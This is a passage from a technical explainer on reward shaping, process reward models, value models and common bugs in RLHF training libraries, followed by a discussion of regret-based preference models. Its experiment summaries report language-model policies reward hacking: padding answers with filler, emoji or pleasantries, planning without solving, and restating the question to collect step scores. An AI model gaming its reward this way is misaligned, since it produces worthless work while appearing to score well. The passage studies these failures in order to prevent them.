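Rewarding each step by the change in the value estimate avoids this problem. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 at the prompt and then 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 after three steps. The rewards are +0.1, +0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.3, the last estimate minus the first, because the intermediate estimates cancel. A filler step that leaves the estimate at 0.8 gets zero reward.

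### The shaping theorem

Researchers ran into this problem long before language models, when they used extra rewards, called "shaping", to guide a learner. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 attempt to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a reward for riding toward the goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

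Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that can't cause this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and pay the following bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, normally 1 for language models. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it.

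The proof uses Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that Q*(s, a) is the expected value of R + γ max Q*(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

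This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the bonus added, so that problem's optimal action values are Q* − Φ. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, the best action doesn't change.

With γ = 1, the same result follows for language models by addition. The bonuses over a whole response add up to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). The prompt's potential is the same for every response to it, so it can't affect which response is best. The potential at the end could differ between responses and change which one is best, so it has to be zero.

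In the toy problem, we can use the early policy's values as the potential: 0.75 at the prompt, 0.5 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the end. The bonus is then −0.25 for opening with A and −0.5 for finishing from there. For B, it is +0.25 for opening and −1 for finishing. Every response's total falls by 0.75, so AC still scores 1 point more than BC, even though A has a lower potential than B. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because the bonus shifts every response's total by the same amount.

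Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any other form of bonus, there are problems in which it changes the best policy.

### What has to happen at the end

Shaping can change which outcome the learner prefers if the potential isn't zero when an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0 and without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the state with the lower original reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this.

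The final potential must also be zero when an episode stops because it hits a time limit. For a language model, this includes responses that reach the token limit, even if the estimator gives the unfinished text a high chance of success.

The three-step example above breaks the rule because it ends with an estimate of 0.8. To satisfy the theorem, the code would have to subtract that 0.8 at the end, which leaves a total of −0.5 for every possible answer. Without the subtraction, the estimate for the finished answer acts as an extra outcome reward. This only doubles the real reward if the estimate is always right, but if it is sometimes wrong, the policy is trained partly toward the estimator's errors.

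Potential-based shaping is also closely related to what PPO already does. Klassen notes that the bonus lowers the value of each state, and of each action there, by Φ(s) under any policy, so the advantages don't change. If Φ is the policy's own value function, the shaped reward for a token is that token's advantage. PPO therefore already uses changes in value estimates as advantages, and including them again as a bonus adds nothing to a run with an accurate value model. When the value model is poor, the bonus can speed up learning, since a good potential leaves the value model less to learn.

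### Four models that can score a partial answer

Most attempts to reward language models step by step use a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer. The meaning of these scores depends on how the reward model is trained, and some of them are value estimates.

| Model | Training label | What a score partway through estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Whether the final answer was correct | How often the policy that wrote the training data succeeds from there |
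| Process reward model with human labels | A person's verdict on each step | Whether the step is correct |
| Process reward model with rollout labels | Whether sampled continuations succeed | How often the model that wrote the continuations succeeds from there |
| Value model | Returns of the current policy | The current policy's expected return |

An outcome reward model predicts whether an answer is correct. In the version that Lambert treats as standard, developers label every token of the answer with the final result, 1 or 0, and train the model with a cross-entropy loss. The loss is lowest when the model's output at each prefix equals the share of training answers continuing from that prefix that were correct. Partway through an answer, the model is therefore a frozen value function for whichever policy wrote the training data. At the end, there is nothing left to generate, so the output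 is a score for the finished answer.

Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models from value functions partly by their data. The outcome reward model learns from fixed labels, while the value function learns from fresh responses from the current policy. This distinction is sound, but Lambert also describes the outcome reward model as learning whether each token is correct. That description is less accurate, because a correct token in a failed answer gets a label of 0.

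Human step labels measure whether a step is correct, rather than how likely the policy is to succeed from there. In the format that Lambert describes, people mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. These labels are expensive. A cheaper alternative is to have a language model continue from each step several times and check how often these continuations, called rollouts, reach the right answer.

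Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight rollouts per step and tried two kinds of label. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, which directly estimates the value function of the model that generated them. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight succeeds. If one rollout succeeds with probability p, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, so a step from which the model succeeds only 10% of the time gets a positive label 57% of the time. The hard label is thus also a value estimate, but for a policy that makes eight attempts and has a perfect checker to pick out a correct one.

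### When rollouts stand in for step labels

Zhang and colleagues argue that using value estimates as rewards confuses two tasks. They write that a process reward model should evaluate whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. Rollouts can mislabel a step because a capable model may recover from a wrong step and answer correctly, while a weak one may fail after a correct step.

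One study trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on different labels and compared them on two tests. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. In the best-of-8 test, the model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
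|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The models rank in opposite order on the two tests, as one would expect if rollout labels teach a model to predict success and human labels teach it to spot errors. But the best-of-8 differences are small, and none of these models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The ProcessBench gap is much stronger evidence, since the human-labeled set was less than a third of the size.

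The rollout labels did worst on difficult problems. On grade-school math, the model trained on them beat the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8 against 44.3 and wrongly found an error in nearly half of the solutions that had none. A likely reason is that the model writing the rollouts often failed to reach the right answer even when it started from correct steps. But a second model, trained on an older public set of rollout labels, made the opposite mistake, accepting 95% of the sound solutions and locating only 4% of the errors.

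Zhang and colleagues addressed this by keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on the error's location. This filtering discarded about 60% of the data and raised ProcessBench performance to roughly the judge's level.

### Experiments that added up step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024; not the Gao who measured over-optimization) ran an experiment close to the one in the double-counting example. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. In some runs they also rewarded each step with a process reward model's score. The labels for that reward model came from rollouts by a 7-billion-parameter model, and a step counted as correct if any of eight rollouts succeeded.

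| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer | 30.6% |
| Correct final answer + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct final answer + raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct final answer + Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct final answer + Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct final answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Training on the raw step scores left the policy much worse than before. The 11.2% accuracy is from the first of five passes over the data, because accuracy fell further in later passes. In one response, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole response received a reward of 146.42, while the main training set-up gave a reward of 5 for a correct answer.

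The outcome reward model neither helped nor hurt. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that it added nothing when the code could already check the answer.

Clip and Delta are two ways to stop a model from padding its solution to collect more reward. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get no reward and bad ones get a penalty. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. It resembles potential-based shaping, except that shaping would subtract the previous step's score. With Delta, the rewards from any step to the end add up to that step's score plus the reward for a correct answer. Padding therefore no longer increases the total, but the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, because a high score on the first step still does.

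Using both repairs prevented the collapse but otherwise improved results only slightly. Compared with training on correct answers alone, MATH scores across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters changed by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the models always chose their most likely next token. When they sampled their answers, scores rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Other kinds of rewards can cause the same trouble. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of human step labels, so its scores were meant to measure correctness. They then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter math model. When they summed the scores in the usual way, training collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

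Besides padding, the policy learned to plan without ever solving anything, because the scorer rated steps that planned a solution highly and steps that carried it out wrongly poorly. When the reward is the sum of the step scores, the policy can collect the high scores for planning and skip the steps that might score low.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. An answer whose steps all score 0.8 is therefore worth 0.8, regardless of its length. The table shows results for the best checkpoint from each run.

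| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores, minimum, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

The runs with step scores took about 30% as many training steps to reach a given accuracy on one test set, MATH-500, as runs with answer checks alone. But with step scores alone, reward hacking returned around step 270. The policy began to reply with phrases like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score for a pleasantry can't reflect that no solution follows. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable.

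### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, want step rewards to produce a better policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues want a model that finds errors. Setlur and colleagues point out that a policy may need to write trivial or even wrong steps before it discovers an answer. They accept that rollout labels estimate a value function and ask how to use one.

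Their answer is to reward the change in the chance of success, and to measure it with a second policy, which they call the prover. Write μ for the prover and V^μ for its value function. The progress of a step that leads from s to s′ is

A^μ = V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s)

If the code added this up over the rest of the response like any other reward, it would get the final result minus V^μ(s). That is the outcome reward again with a baseline subtracted, so the prover would have no effect on the goal. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step with its own progress only. The update raises or lowers the probability of a step in proportion to

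Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

where Q^π is the current policy's expected outcome after the step and α sets the weight of the bonus.

In the toy problem, A is worse than B by 0.5 under the early policy, so the outcome reward alone pushes the policy away from A, even though A begins the best response. If the later policy is the prover, A is better than B by 0.8 under that policy. With α = 1, the combined signal then favors A by 0.3, even before the early policy has learned to follow A with C.

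The bonus can also do harm. If the early policy is instead the prover for the later one, any α above 1.6 pushes the later policy back toward B. Both cases fit Setlur and colleagues' analysis, in which a prover helps more when its progress scores vary widely across the policy's possible steps, and less when those scores conflict with the policy's own advantages.

If the policy is its own prover, adding the bonus to the outcome reward does not change the direction of the update.

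A very strong prover isn't much use either, because it succeeds from almost anywhere. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another. A prover that gets four tries, with a perfect checker, succeeds 34% and 76% of the time, so the gap between the two steps roughly doubles. With 32 tries, it succeeds 97% and nearly 100% of the time, and the gap almost vanishes. When Setlur and colleagues used these provers to guide a search through possible solutions, the one with four tries worked best.

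Strong provers cause problems when the reward for a step is the prover's chance of success after that step, rather than the change in that chance. A step that only restates the question leaves a strong prover's chance of success near 100%, so it earns almost the maximum reward without making progress. Policies trained this way learned only to rephrase the question.

After training with a progress bonus, policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters were more than 7 points more accurate on math problems than after training with outcome rewards alone. They also needed only about a sixth as much training to match the outcome-only accuracy.

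Delta is closely related to this method. It credits each step with its own score plus the final result, and a step's score differs from its progress only by the estimate at the previous step, which acts as a baseline. Apart from the last step, the two methods therefore give the same average update when they use the same scorer and full returns. Gao, Xu and colleagues still saw much smaller gains, possibly because their scorer was in effect a strong prover. It was a 7-billion-parameter model with eight tries, grading the steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The studies also used different models and training methods, so this explanation is only a guess.

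### When step rewards help

Dense rewards can help most when the policy rarely succeeds. An outcome reward lowers the probability of every step in a failed answer, including the good ones, while a progress bonus can still raise the probability of steps that made a correct answer more likely. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with this bonus, combined with a search over 16 or 32 candidates, solved many problems that the starting policy had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

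The bonus can still work when the estimator is out of date. Setlur and colleagues kept their provers fixed, and the policy overtook them within a few updates, but the gains continued. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice even for the 9-billion-parameter policy. A prover can be useful while it lags behind the policy because, unlike a value model, it has to distinguish between the policy's steps rather than predict how often the policy will succeed.

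## Implementation mistakes and how to detect them

Setlur and colleagues deliberately put value estimates into the reward. Training code can also use the reward model in place of the value model, or the reverse, by accident. Code with this mistake often runs without an error because both models take text as input and output numbers.

### How four libraries name and load the models

TRL is Hugging Face's library for post-training. OpenRLHF and verl are open libraries for large-scale reinforcement learning, and DeepSpeed-Chat is a Microsoft pipeline from 2023 that copies InstructGPT's three stages. They offer different options for the reward and value models. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* and verl's *Config Explanation* document these options for the first three.

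| Library | Reward model option | Value model option | Value model's starting weights in an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | `reward_model` | `value_model` | The command gives no path |
| OpenRLHF | `--reward.*` | `--critic.*` | The command gives no path |
| verl | `reward_model` | `critic` | The same model as the policy |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | `critic_model_name_or_path` | `critic_model_name_or_path` | The reward model |

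Several other names are misleading. In OpenRLHF, `--ds.value_head_prefix` sets the name of the reward model's output layer, and `--critic.freezing_steps` freezes the policy while the value model warms up. In verl's evaluation settings, `reward_model_key` is the dataset column with the reference answers. The tutorial *a better practice to define reward model with huggingfaces transformers* defines a reward model whose output layer is named `value_head`.

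### Taking the value head for the reward model

In *Models cofigurations for RLHF*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's course forum, a learner asked whether a TRL model "with value head" was the model to train, the reference model or the classifier that supplied the reward, and why it had a value head. The only reply, "That seems to be right", answered neither question.

The combined model is a single network containing the model to train and the value model, with one output layer for next-token probabilities and another for value estimates. The classifier is a separate model. Learners also asked, there and in *#week3 lab*, why the code copies the combined model to make the reference model. The KL penalty needs only the copy's token probabilities, so the copy's value head is unused.

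The forum documents the confusion, but the effects of using the value head as the reward model are inferred here from the definitions. TRL initializes the head randomly by default, so PPO would start by maximizing an arbitrary function of the text. The value loss would then train the head on returns computed from its own outputs, without any human comparisons. Scores might rise while the responses got no better, and runs with different random seeds would reward different text. Testing the scorer on held-out comparisons before PPO catches this, because a random head picks the preferred response about half the time.

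TRL's settings make a similar mistake easy. The default for `reward_model_path` is Pythia 160M, a plain language model that was never trained on comparisons. The quick-start command also uses a plain language model, which Hugging Face describes as a "dummy reward model" for checking that the code runs. Anyone who replaces the policy and the data but forgets to change `reward_model_path` will train against a meaningless score.

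In another course thread, *Week3 lab, the part given to the reward model using human feedback*, a learner asked whether any language model can serve as a reward model. Most language models can, but only after training on comparisons.

Even a trained checkpoint can have the wrong kind of output. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* warns that the usual Hugging Face class outputs one number per category, and that many published reward models have more than one category. Code that reads the wrong number may reward the opposite of what the developer wants, in which case accuracy on held-out comparisons would be well below 50%.

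### Updating the reward model on returns

*Deepspeed Chat*, a reader's notes on the DeepSpeed-Chat release, repeats a description of PPO training as updating the "actor and reward models". PPO updates the policy (the "actor") and the value model. The wording error is documented, but the failure it could cause is again only a deduction.

If a developer follows that description and trains the reward model with the value loss, the loss pulls the model's outputs at earlier tokens toward the returns. Nothing trains the output at the end token to keep matching people's choices, and it drifts because it shares weights with the other outputs. The returns then drift too, because the code computes them from the end-token output. Without KL penalties, a network that gave every response a score of 3 would fit its own returns perfectly, even though it had lost everything it learned from the comparisons.

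If the reward model's weights are mistakenly updated during PPO, a fixed response gets a different score later in the run. This can be detected by scoring a few hundred saved comparisons before and during PPO; the scores should match apart from rounding. A restart can also expose the error, because verl's checkpoints hold only the policy and the value model. The restarted run would load the original reward model, and the average score would jump.

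This mistake is hard to make with OpenRLHF's options. Its *RL Training Guide* describes PPO's two trained models as the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value model), each with its own optimizer, and the reward model has no optimizer settings. In one example command, the critic's learning rate is 18 times the actor's.

### Ranking finished responses with the value model

OpenRLHF can save the value model after training with `--critic.save_value_network`. A developer choosing the best of several responses could then load the value model instead of the reward model. None of the documents here reports this mistake, but its consequences can be inferred from the definitions of the two models.

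Code written for a reward model reads the output at the end token, but PPO never trains the value model there. If the code reads one token earlier, a perfect value model would rank responses almost correctly, because only the end token remains to be written. If it reads much earlier, the ranking depends on the policy. At the first token of each response, the early policy's values are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so BC would rank above AC, even though BC scores 1 and AC scores 2.

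One sign of the mistake is that the ranking of the same saved responses changes between checkpoints from the same PPO run. Preference accuracy on finished responses is also likely to be lower than the reward model's.

### Reading the score at the wrong token

Training code pads the responses in a batch to the same length. Huang and colleagues find the end token by locating the first padding token and moving back one position. If the code reads the reward from a different position, it gets a value that the Bradley–Terry loss never trained.

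A reward model can take its score from the wrong token if its settings define no padding token. In that case, Hugging Face's classifier "simply takes the last value in each row of the batch", according to the documentation reproduced in the tutorial. This is correct when the padding is on the left, as in OpenRLHF's example code. When the padding is on the right, every response shorter than the longest one gets its score from a padding token, so its score can depend on which other responses are in the batch.

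Another error is using the end token as the padding token, as in an example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from an older version of the library. The search for the first padding token would then find the end token, and the code would step back one token and take the score at the last word. For the summary whose token scores Huang and colleagues printed, this would give 0.24 instead of 0.65.

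A good check is to score each response alone and again in a mixed batch. The two scores should nearly match. When Huang and colleagues switched from left to right padding, their largest reward model's average score changed by only about 0.0005.

The code can also read the right score but add it at the wrong step. A DeepSpeed-Chat user reported that the library added the score at the step that predicts the first padding token, a step the policy loss ignores. The last real token then gets credit only indirectly, through GAE. Printing the tokens, loss mask, rewards and value estimates of one short response side by side would show the misalignment.

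### Responses with no end token

A response that reaches the length limit may have no end token, which leaves its score undefined. Huang and colleagues believe that OpenAI's original summarization code handled this in three steps:

1. The policy always generates a fixed number of tokens, even after it writes an end token.
2. The code replaces everything after the first end token with padding.
3. The reward model scores the result. If there is no end token, the code replaces the score with −1.

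The fixed score gives every response a defined reward and discourages long summaries that never end. The libraries handle unfinished responses differently, and the table shows how this changes two arbitrary scores.

| Treatment of an unfinished response | Reward model outputs 4 | Reward model outputs −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: replace with −1 | −1 | −1 |
| TRL: subtract 1 | 3 | −5 |
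| OpenRLHF: multiply by 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| OpenRLHF: replace with a negative number, here −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only replacing an unfinished response's score discards the undefined value. Subtracting a penalty can still leave the response scored above a good finished one, and multiplying the score by a factor below 1 raises it when it is negative. Multiplication makes sense for scores from a program that outputs 0 or 1, but not for scores from a preference model whose zero point is arbitrary. TRL's penalty is off by default, although its documentation recommends using it.

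The policy may fail to generate end tokens because of the padding mistake described above. Huang and colleagues explain that if the padding and end tokens are the same, supervised fine-tuning ignores both, so the model never learns to stop. TRL logs the number of end tokens as `val/num_eos_tokens`. If that number is low, developers should check the padding settings before increasing the penalty.

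### Changing the reward model without refitting the value model

Suppose a developer switches to a reward model that scores every response 5 points higher. A value model that was accurate before the switch is now 5 too low everywhere. With λ at 1 and no KL penalties, each token's advantage is therefore 5 too high early in training, before any advantage normalization.

| Response | First token, before | First token, after | Second token, before | Second token, after |
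|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1.25 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| AD | −0.75 | 4.25 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| BC or BD | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0 | 5 |

Every advantage is now positive, even for D after A, so PPO pushes up the probability of whatever the policy sampled. The extra 5 averages out over many samples, as any baseline error does, but it makes the gradient estimate from each batch much noisier.

Many PPO programs partly hide this problem. Huang and colleagues' code whitens the advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. With λ at 1, this removes the extra 5 completely. With λ at 0.95, the extra amount in a 53-token summary is 5 at the last token but only 0.35 at the first. Subtracting the average of about 1.8 leaves a bonus on late tokens and a penalty on early ones. A token gets more of the extra amount when the response ends soon after it, so the policy may learn to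 stop early, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' runs.

This failure is inferred, but a restart can easily create the conditions for it. By default, verl resumes from the latest checkpoint, which includes the value model. A developer who changes the reward model's path and restarts therefore gets the new reward model with the old value model.

Comparing the average return with the average value estimate before updating the policy reveals a constant mismatch between the two. Explained variance would not reflect this error, but the value loss would jump on the first batch.

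If the new reward model scores every response 5 points higher, adding 5 to the bias of the value model's output layer fixes the problem immediately. Most new reward models also change the differences between scores, so the value model needs value pretraining again. OpenRLHF's `--critic.freezing_steps` and verl's `critic_warmup` do this at the start of a run. The verl setting defaults to 0, and a resumed run that keeps its old step count may already be past the warm-up period.

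Renormalizing the scores can cause the same mismatch even when the reward model is unchanged. OpenRLHF can subtract a running average from the scores and divide them by a running standard deviation. As the policy improves, the average rises and the same response gets a lower normalized score, so the value model has to keep adjusting. The division also changes the objective, because halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β.

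A uniform shift can be harmful if the code limits the scores. OpenRLHF limits them to between −10 and 10 by default. If a developer narrowed this to between −5 and 5, the shifted scores of 7, 5, 6 and 6 would all become 5, and the policy would have nothing to learn from them.

Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards of individual tokens but keeps their average. It made the summaries shorter, perhaps because the formula penalizes each token that the policy writes. For example, if every response has 53 tokens and a single reward of 3 at the end, whitening changes the reward at each earlier token from 0 to −0.08, and the value model has to learn this small penalty.

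### Checklist

| | Reward model | Value model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt and a finished response, including its end token | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Output to use | The number at the end token | The number at the last token of each prefix |
| Training target | People's choices between two responses | The current policy's returns |
| Update schedule | Before PPO, then frozen for the whole run | On every PPO batch, and before the policy trains on a new or rescaled reward |
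| Proper test | Accuracy on held-out comparisons, including some of the current policy's responses | Average error and explained variance on new responses from the current policy |

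## Do human comparisons measure reward or advantage?

The checklist assumes that a model trained on people's comparisons learns a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, dispute this. They argue that people judge a piece of behavior by how far it falls short of the best available decisions, so a model fitted to their choices learns something closer to an advantage. The argument has three steps:

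1. People's choices depend on regret, which measures this shortfall, rather than on the reward collected.
2. The usual training loss fits whatever per-step quantity explains the choices.
3. The fitted function therefore approximates the advantage under the best possible policy, and developers mistake it for a reward.

### Two models of how people choose

Much of this research asks people to compare segments, which are short stretches of behavior like the video clips that Christiano and colleagues used. The partial-return model assumes that people tend to choose the segment that collects more reward:

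P(people choose segment 1) = σ(Σ₁ r(s, a) − Σ₂ r(s, a))

Σ₁ and Σ₂ add up the steps of each segment, and σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry loss.

The regret model replaces the reward with the optimal advantage:

Adv\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) are the expected returns under the best possible policy, before and after choosing action a. The optimal advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, and people tend to choose the segment with less of it:

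P(people choose segment 1) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

If every action has a certain result, the values in the middle of the segment cancel:

regret = V\*(start) − (rewards in the segment + V\*(end))

Regret therefore takes account of where a segment begins and ends, which partial return ignores.

Suppose an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. People compare two segments, one with two steps toward the goal and one with two steps away from it. Both segments have a return of −2. The steps toward the goal are the best ones available, so their regret is 0. Each step away has a regret of 2, because it uses one step and leaves the agent one step farther from the goal, so the regret of that segment is 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the steps toward the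 goal 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what people would do.

The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high return, but it is still a bad decision, and the regret model scores it as one.

### What people chose in a delivery game

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, with rewards shown in dollars: +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and a small cost for most moves. They then chose between the two segments in each pair. The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate what each model predicted.

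| Model of choice | Average loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits people's choices better than partial return does, but neither fits closely. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice people made, compared with 54% for partial return.

Better evidence comes from pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount. Among these, people still favored the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so something besides the collected reward was affecting their choices. The task didn't favor the regret model, either. That model assumes that people recognize good decisions, but the researchers made the best route hard to spot.

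But people may have judged the quality of the decisions, or they may just have looked at where the van ended up. The results fit either explanation because each move in the game had only one possible result, so regret depends only on the rewards and on the values of the start and end states. The data are stronger evidence that people look ahead than that they compare each decision with the best one.

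The wording of the question can also affect what people's choices measure. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked one group "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording shifted choices slightly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift toward regret. Each group had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed small effects.

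Teaching people to calculate partial return or regret had a clearer effect when they made choices in the same game. The untrained groups already leaned toward regret. So the first step of the argument has reasonable support in grid games, but it describes a tendency that instructions can change.

### Using the optimal advantage as a reward

Training fits a function g to people's choices between two segments. In both the partial return and regret models, the probability of a choice depends on the sum of g over one segment minus its sum over the other. The training code is the same for both, but g approximates the reward if people's choices follow partial return and the optimal advantage if they follow regret.

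If g equals the optimal advantage exactly, using it as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. No action earns more than zero, and every state has at least one action that earns exactly zero. The policies with the highest return are therefore those that always take a zero-reward action, and these actions are also optimal under the original reward.

In the toy problem, the best possible return is 2 from the prompt, 2 from A and 1 from B (without KL penalties). The optimal advantages are:

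| Response | First token | Second token | Total | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AD | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| BC | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| BD | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Every total is the original score minus 2, so the differences between responses stay the same. This is potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential. It also makes learning easier, because each token's reward already reflects its long-term consequences. In 100 simulated grids, Knox and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the optimal advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was only an approximation fitted to simulated choices.

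Reinforcement learning isn't strictly necessary here. An agent that knows the optimal advantage can just take the highest-scoring action in each state.

### When errors make an agent go in circles

A learned approximation won't have a maximum of exactly zero in every state. Adding the same number to g at every step doesn't change its predictions for segments of equal length, so comparisons may not determine that number.

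The constant matters if an agent can return to an earlier state. If g sums to +0.1 around a loop on the grid, an agent can earn unlimited reward by circling it forever and never reaching the goal. If g sums to a negative number around every loop, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. An agent that only takes the highest-scoring action in each state avoids both problems, because adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

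Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of g in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. The two uses performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the total of the best loop correctly predicted which use would do better. In the remaining two, both did nearly as well as possible.

Their practical remedy is to let training segments run past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each added step. This gives g a fixed zero point, and it moved g's maximum in each state closer to zero. They advise against subtracting the maximum to force it to zero, because that could change the best policy if people's choices did follow partial return.

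The simulated choices in these experiments all came from the regret model, so the experiments show what happens if the first step of the argument is true but can't be evidence that it is. They do help explain why treating g as a reward has worked so well in practice.

The looping problem doesn't occur in ordinary RLHF for language models. Each token makes the prefix longer, so the policy can't return to an earlier state, and the training code reads the reward model's score only once per response.

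### Two complete responses to one prompt

Knox and colleagues treat a language model's whole response as one action and the user's next message as the environment's reaction. They regard writing the response token by token as a way of carrying out that action.

If nothing follows the response, its regret is V\*(x) − r(x, y). Two responses to the same prompt share the same V\*(x), so it cancels:

regret₂ − regret₁ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

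The right-hand side is the difference in reward, so the two preference models make identical predictions. In the toy problem, AC has a regret of 0 and AD a regret of 2. The regret model predicts that people will choose AC with probability σ(2), or 88%, just as the Bradley–Terry model does. Treating each token as an action gives the same result, because the optimal advantages in the table add up to the score minus 2.

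The two interpretations differ only in their zero point. The optimal advantage is zero for the best possible response to each prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the zero point, so the fitted score can be read as either a reward or an optimal advantage, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Calling the fitted model a "reward model" is therefore harmless in this setting, which covers tasks such as summarization.

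Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues agree that training on single responses removes the difference between the preference models.

### Conversations with several turns

The two models can disagree when the conversation continues. Suppose a user asks for help with a broken program but doesn't include the error message. One reply guesses at the cause, which is worth 1 now and leads to nothing more. Another asks to see the message, which is worth 0 now but leads to a correct fix worth 2. The partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will choose the guess, while the regret model predicts that 73% will choose the question, because the guess falls 1 short of the best total.

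This matters because developers often fit a reward model to comparisons of the next reply and then train the policy to maximize each reply's score separately. That teaches the policy to guess if labelers look only at the immediate result, but to ask if they already consider the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and the dialogue agent Sparrow were built for conversation, yet their training ignored later turns. Ignoring later turns is unjustified under the partial-return model but makes sense under the regret model, because there the score already includes the later consequences.

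Their proposal changes the interpretation without changing the training code. The difference would matter in practice if developers wanted to train a policy on whole conversations by adding up scores from several turns. Each turn has a different prompt, so each score can include a different unknown constant, and the sum could arbitrarily favor some conversations. Learning a true reward from choices that follow regret would avoid this, but the known method needs an estimate of the optimal advantage, which changes with every update to the reward function. Knox and colleagues describe this as a research challenge for language models.

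It is also unclear whether labelers look ahead when they compare chatbot replies. The experiments above used vans and grids, and a labeler with a short deadline may behave differently from someone who has practiced driving the van.

### What if people are wrong about the future?

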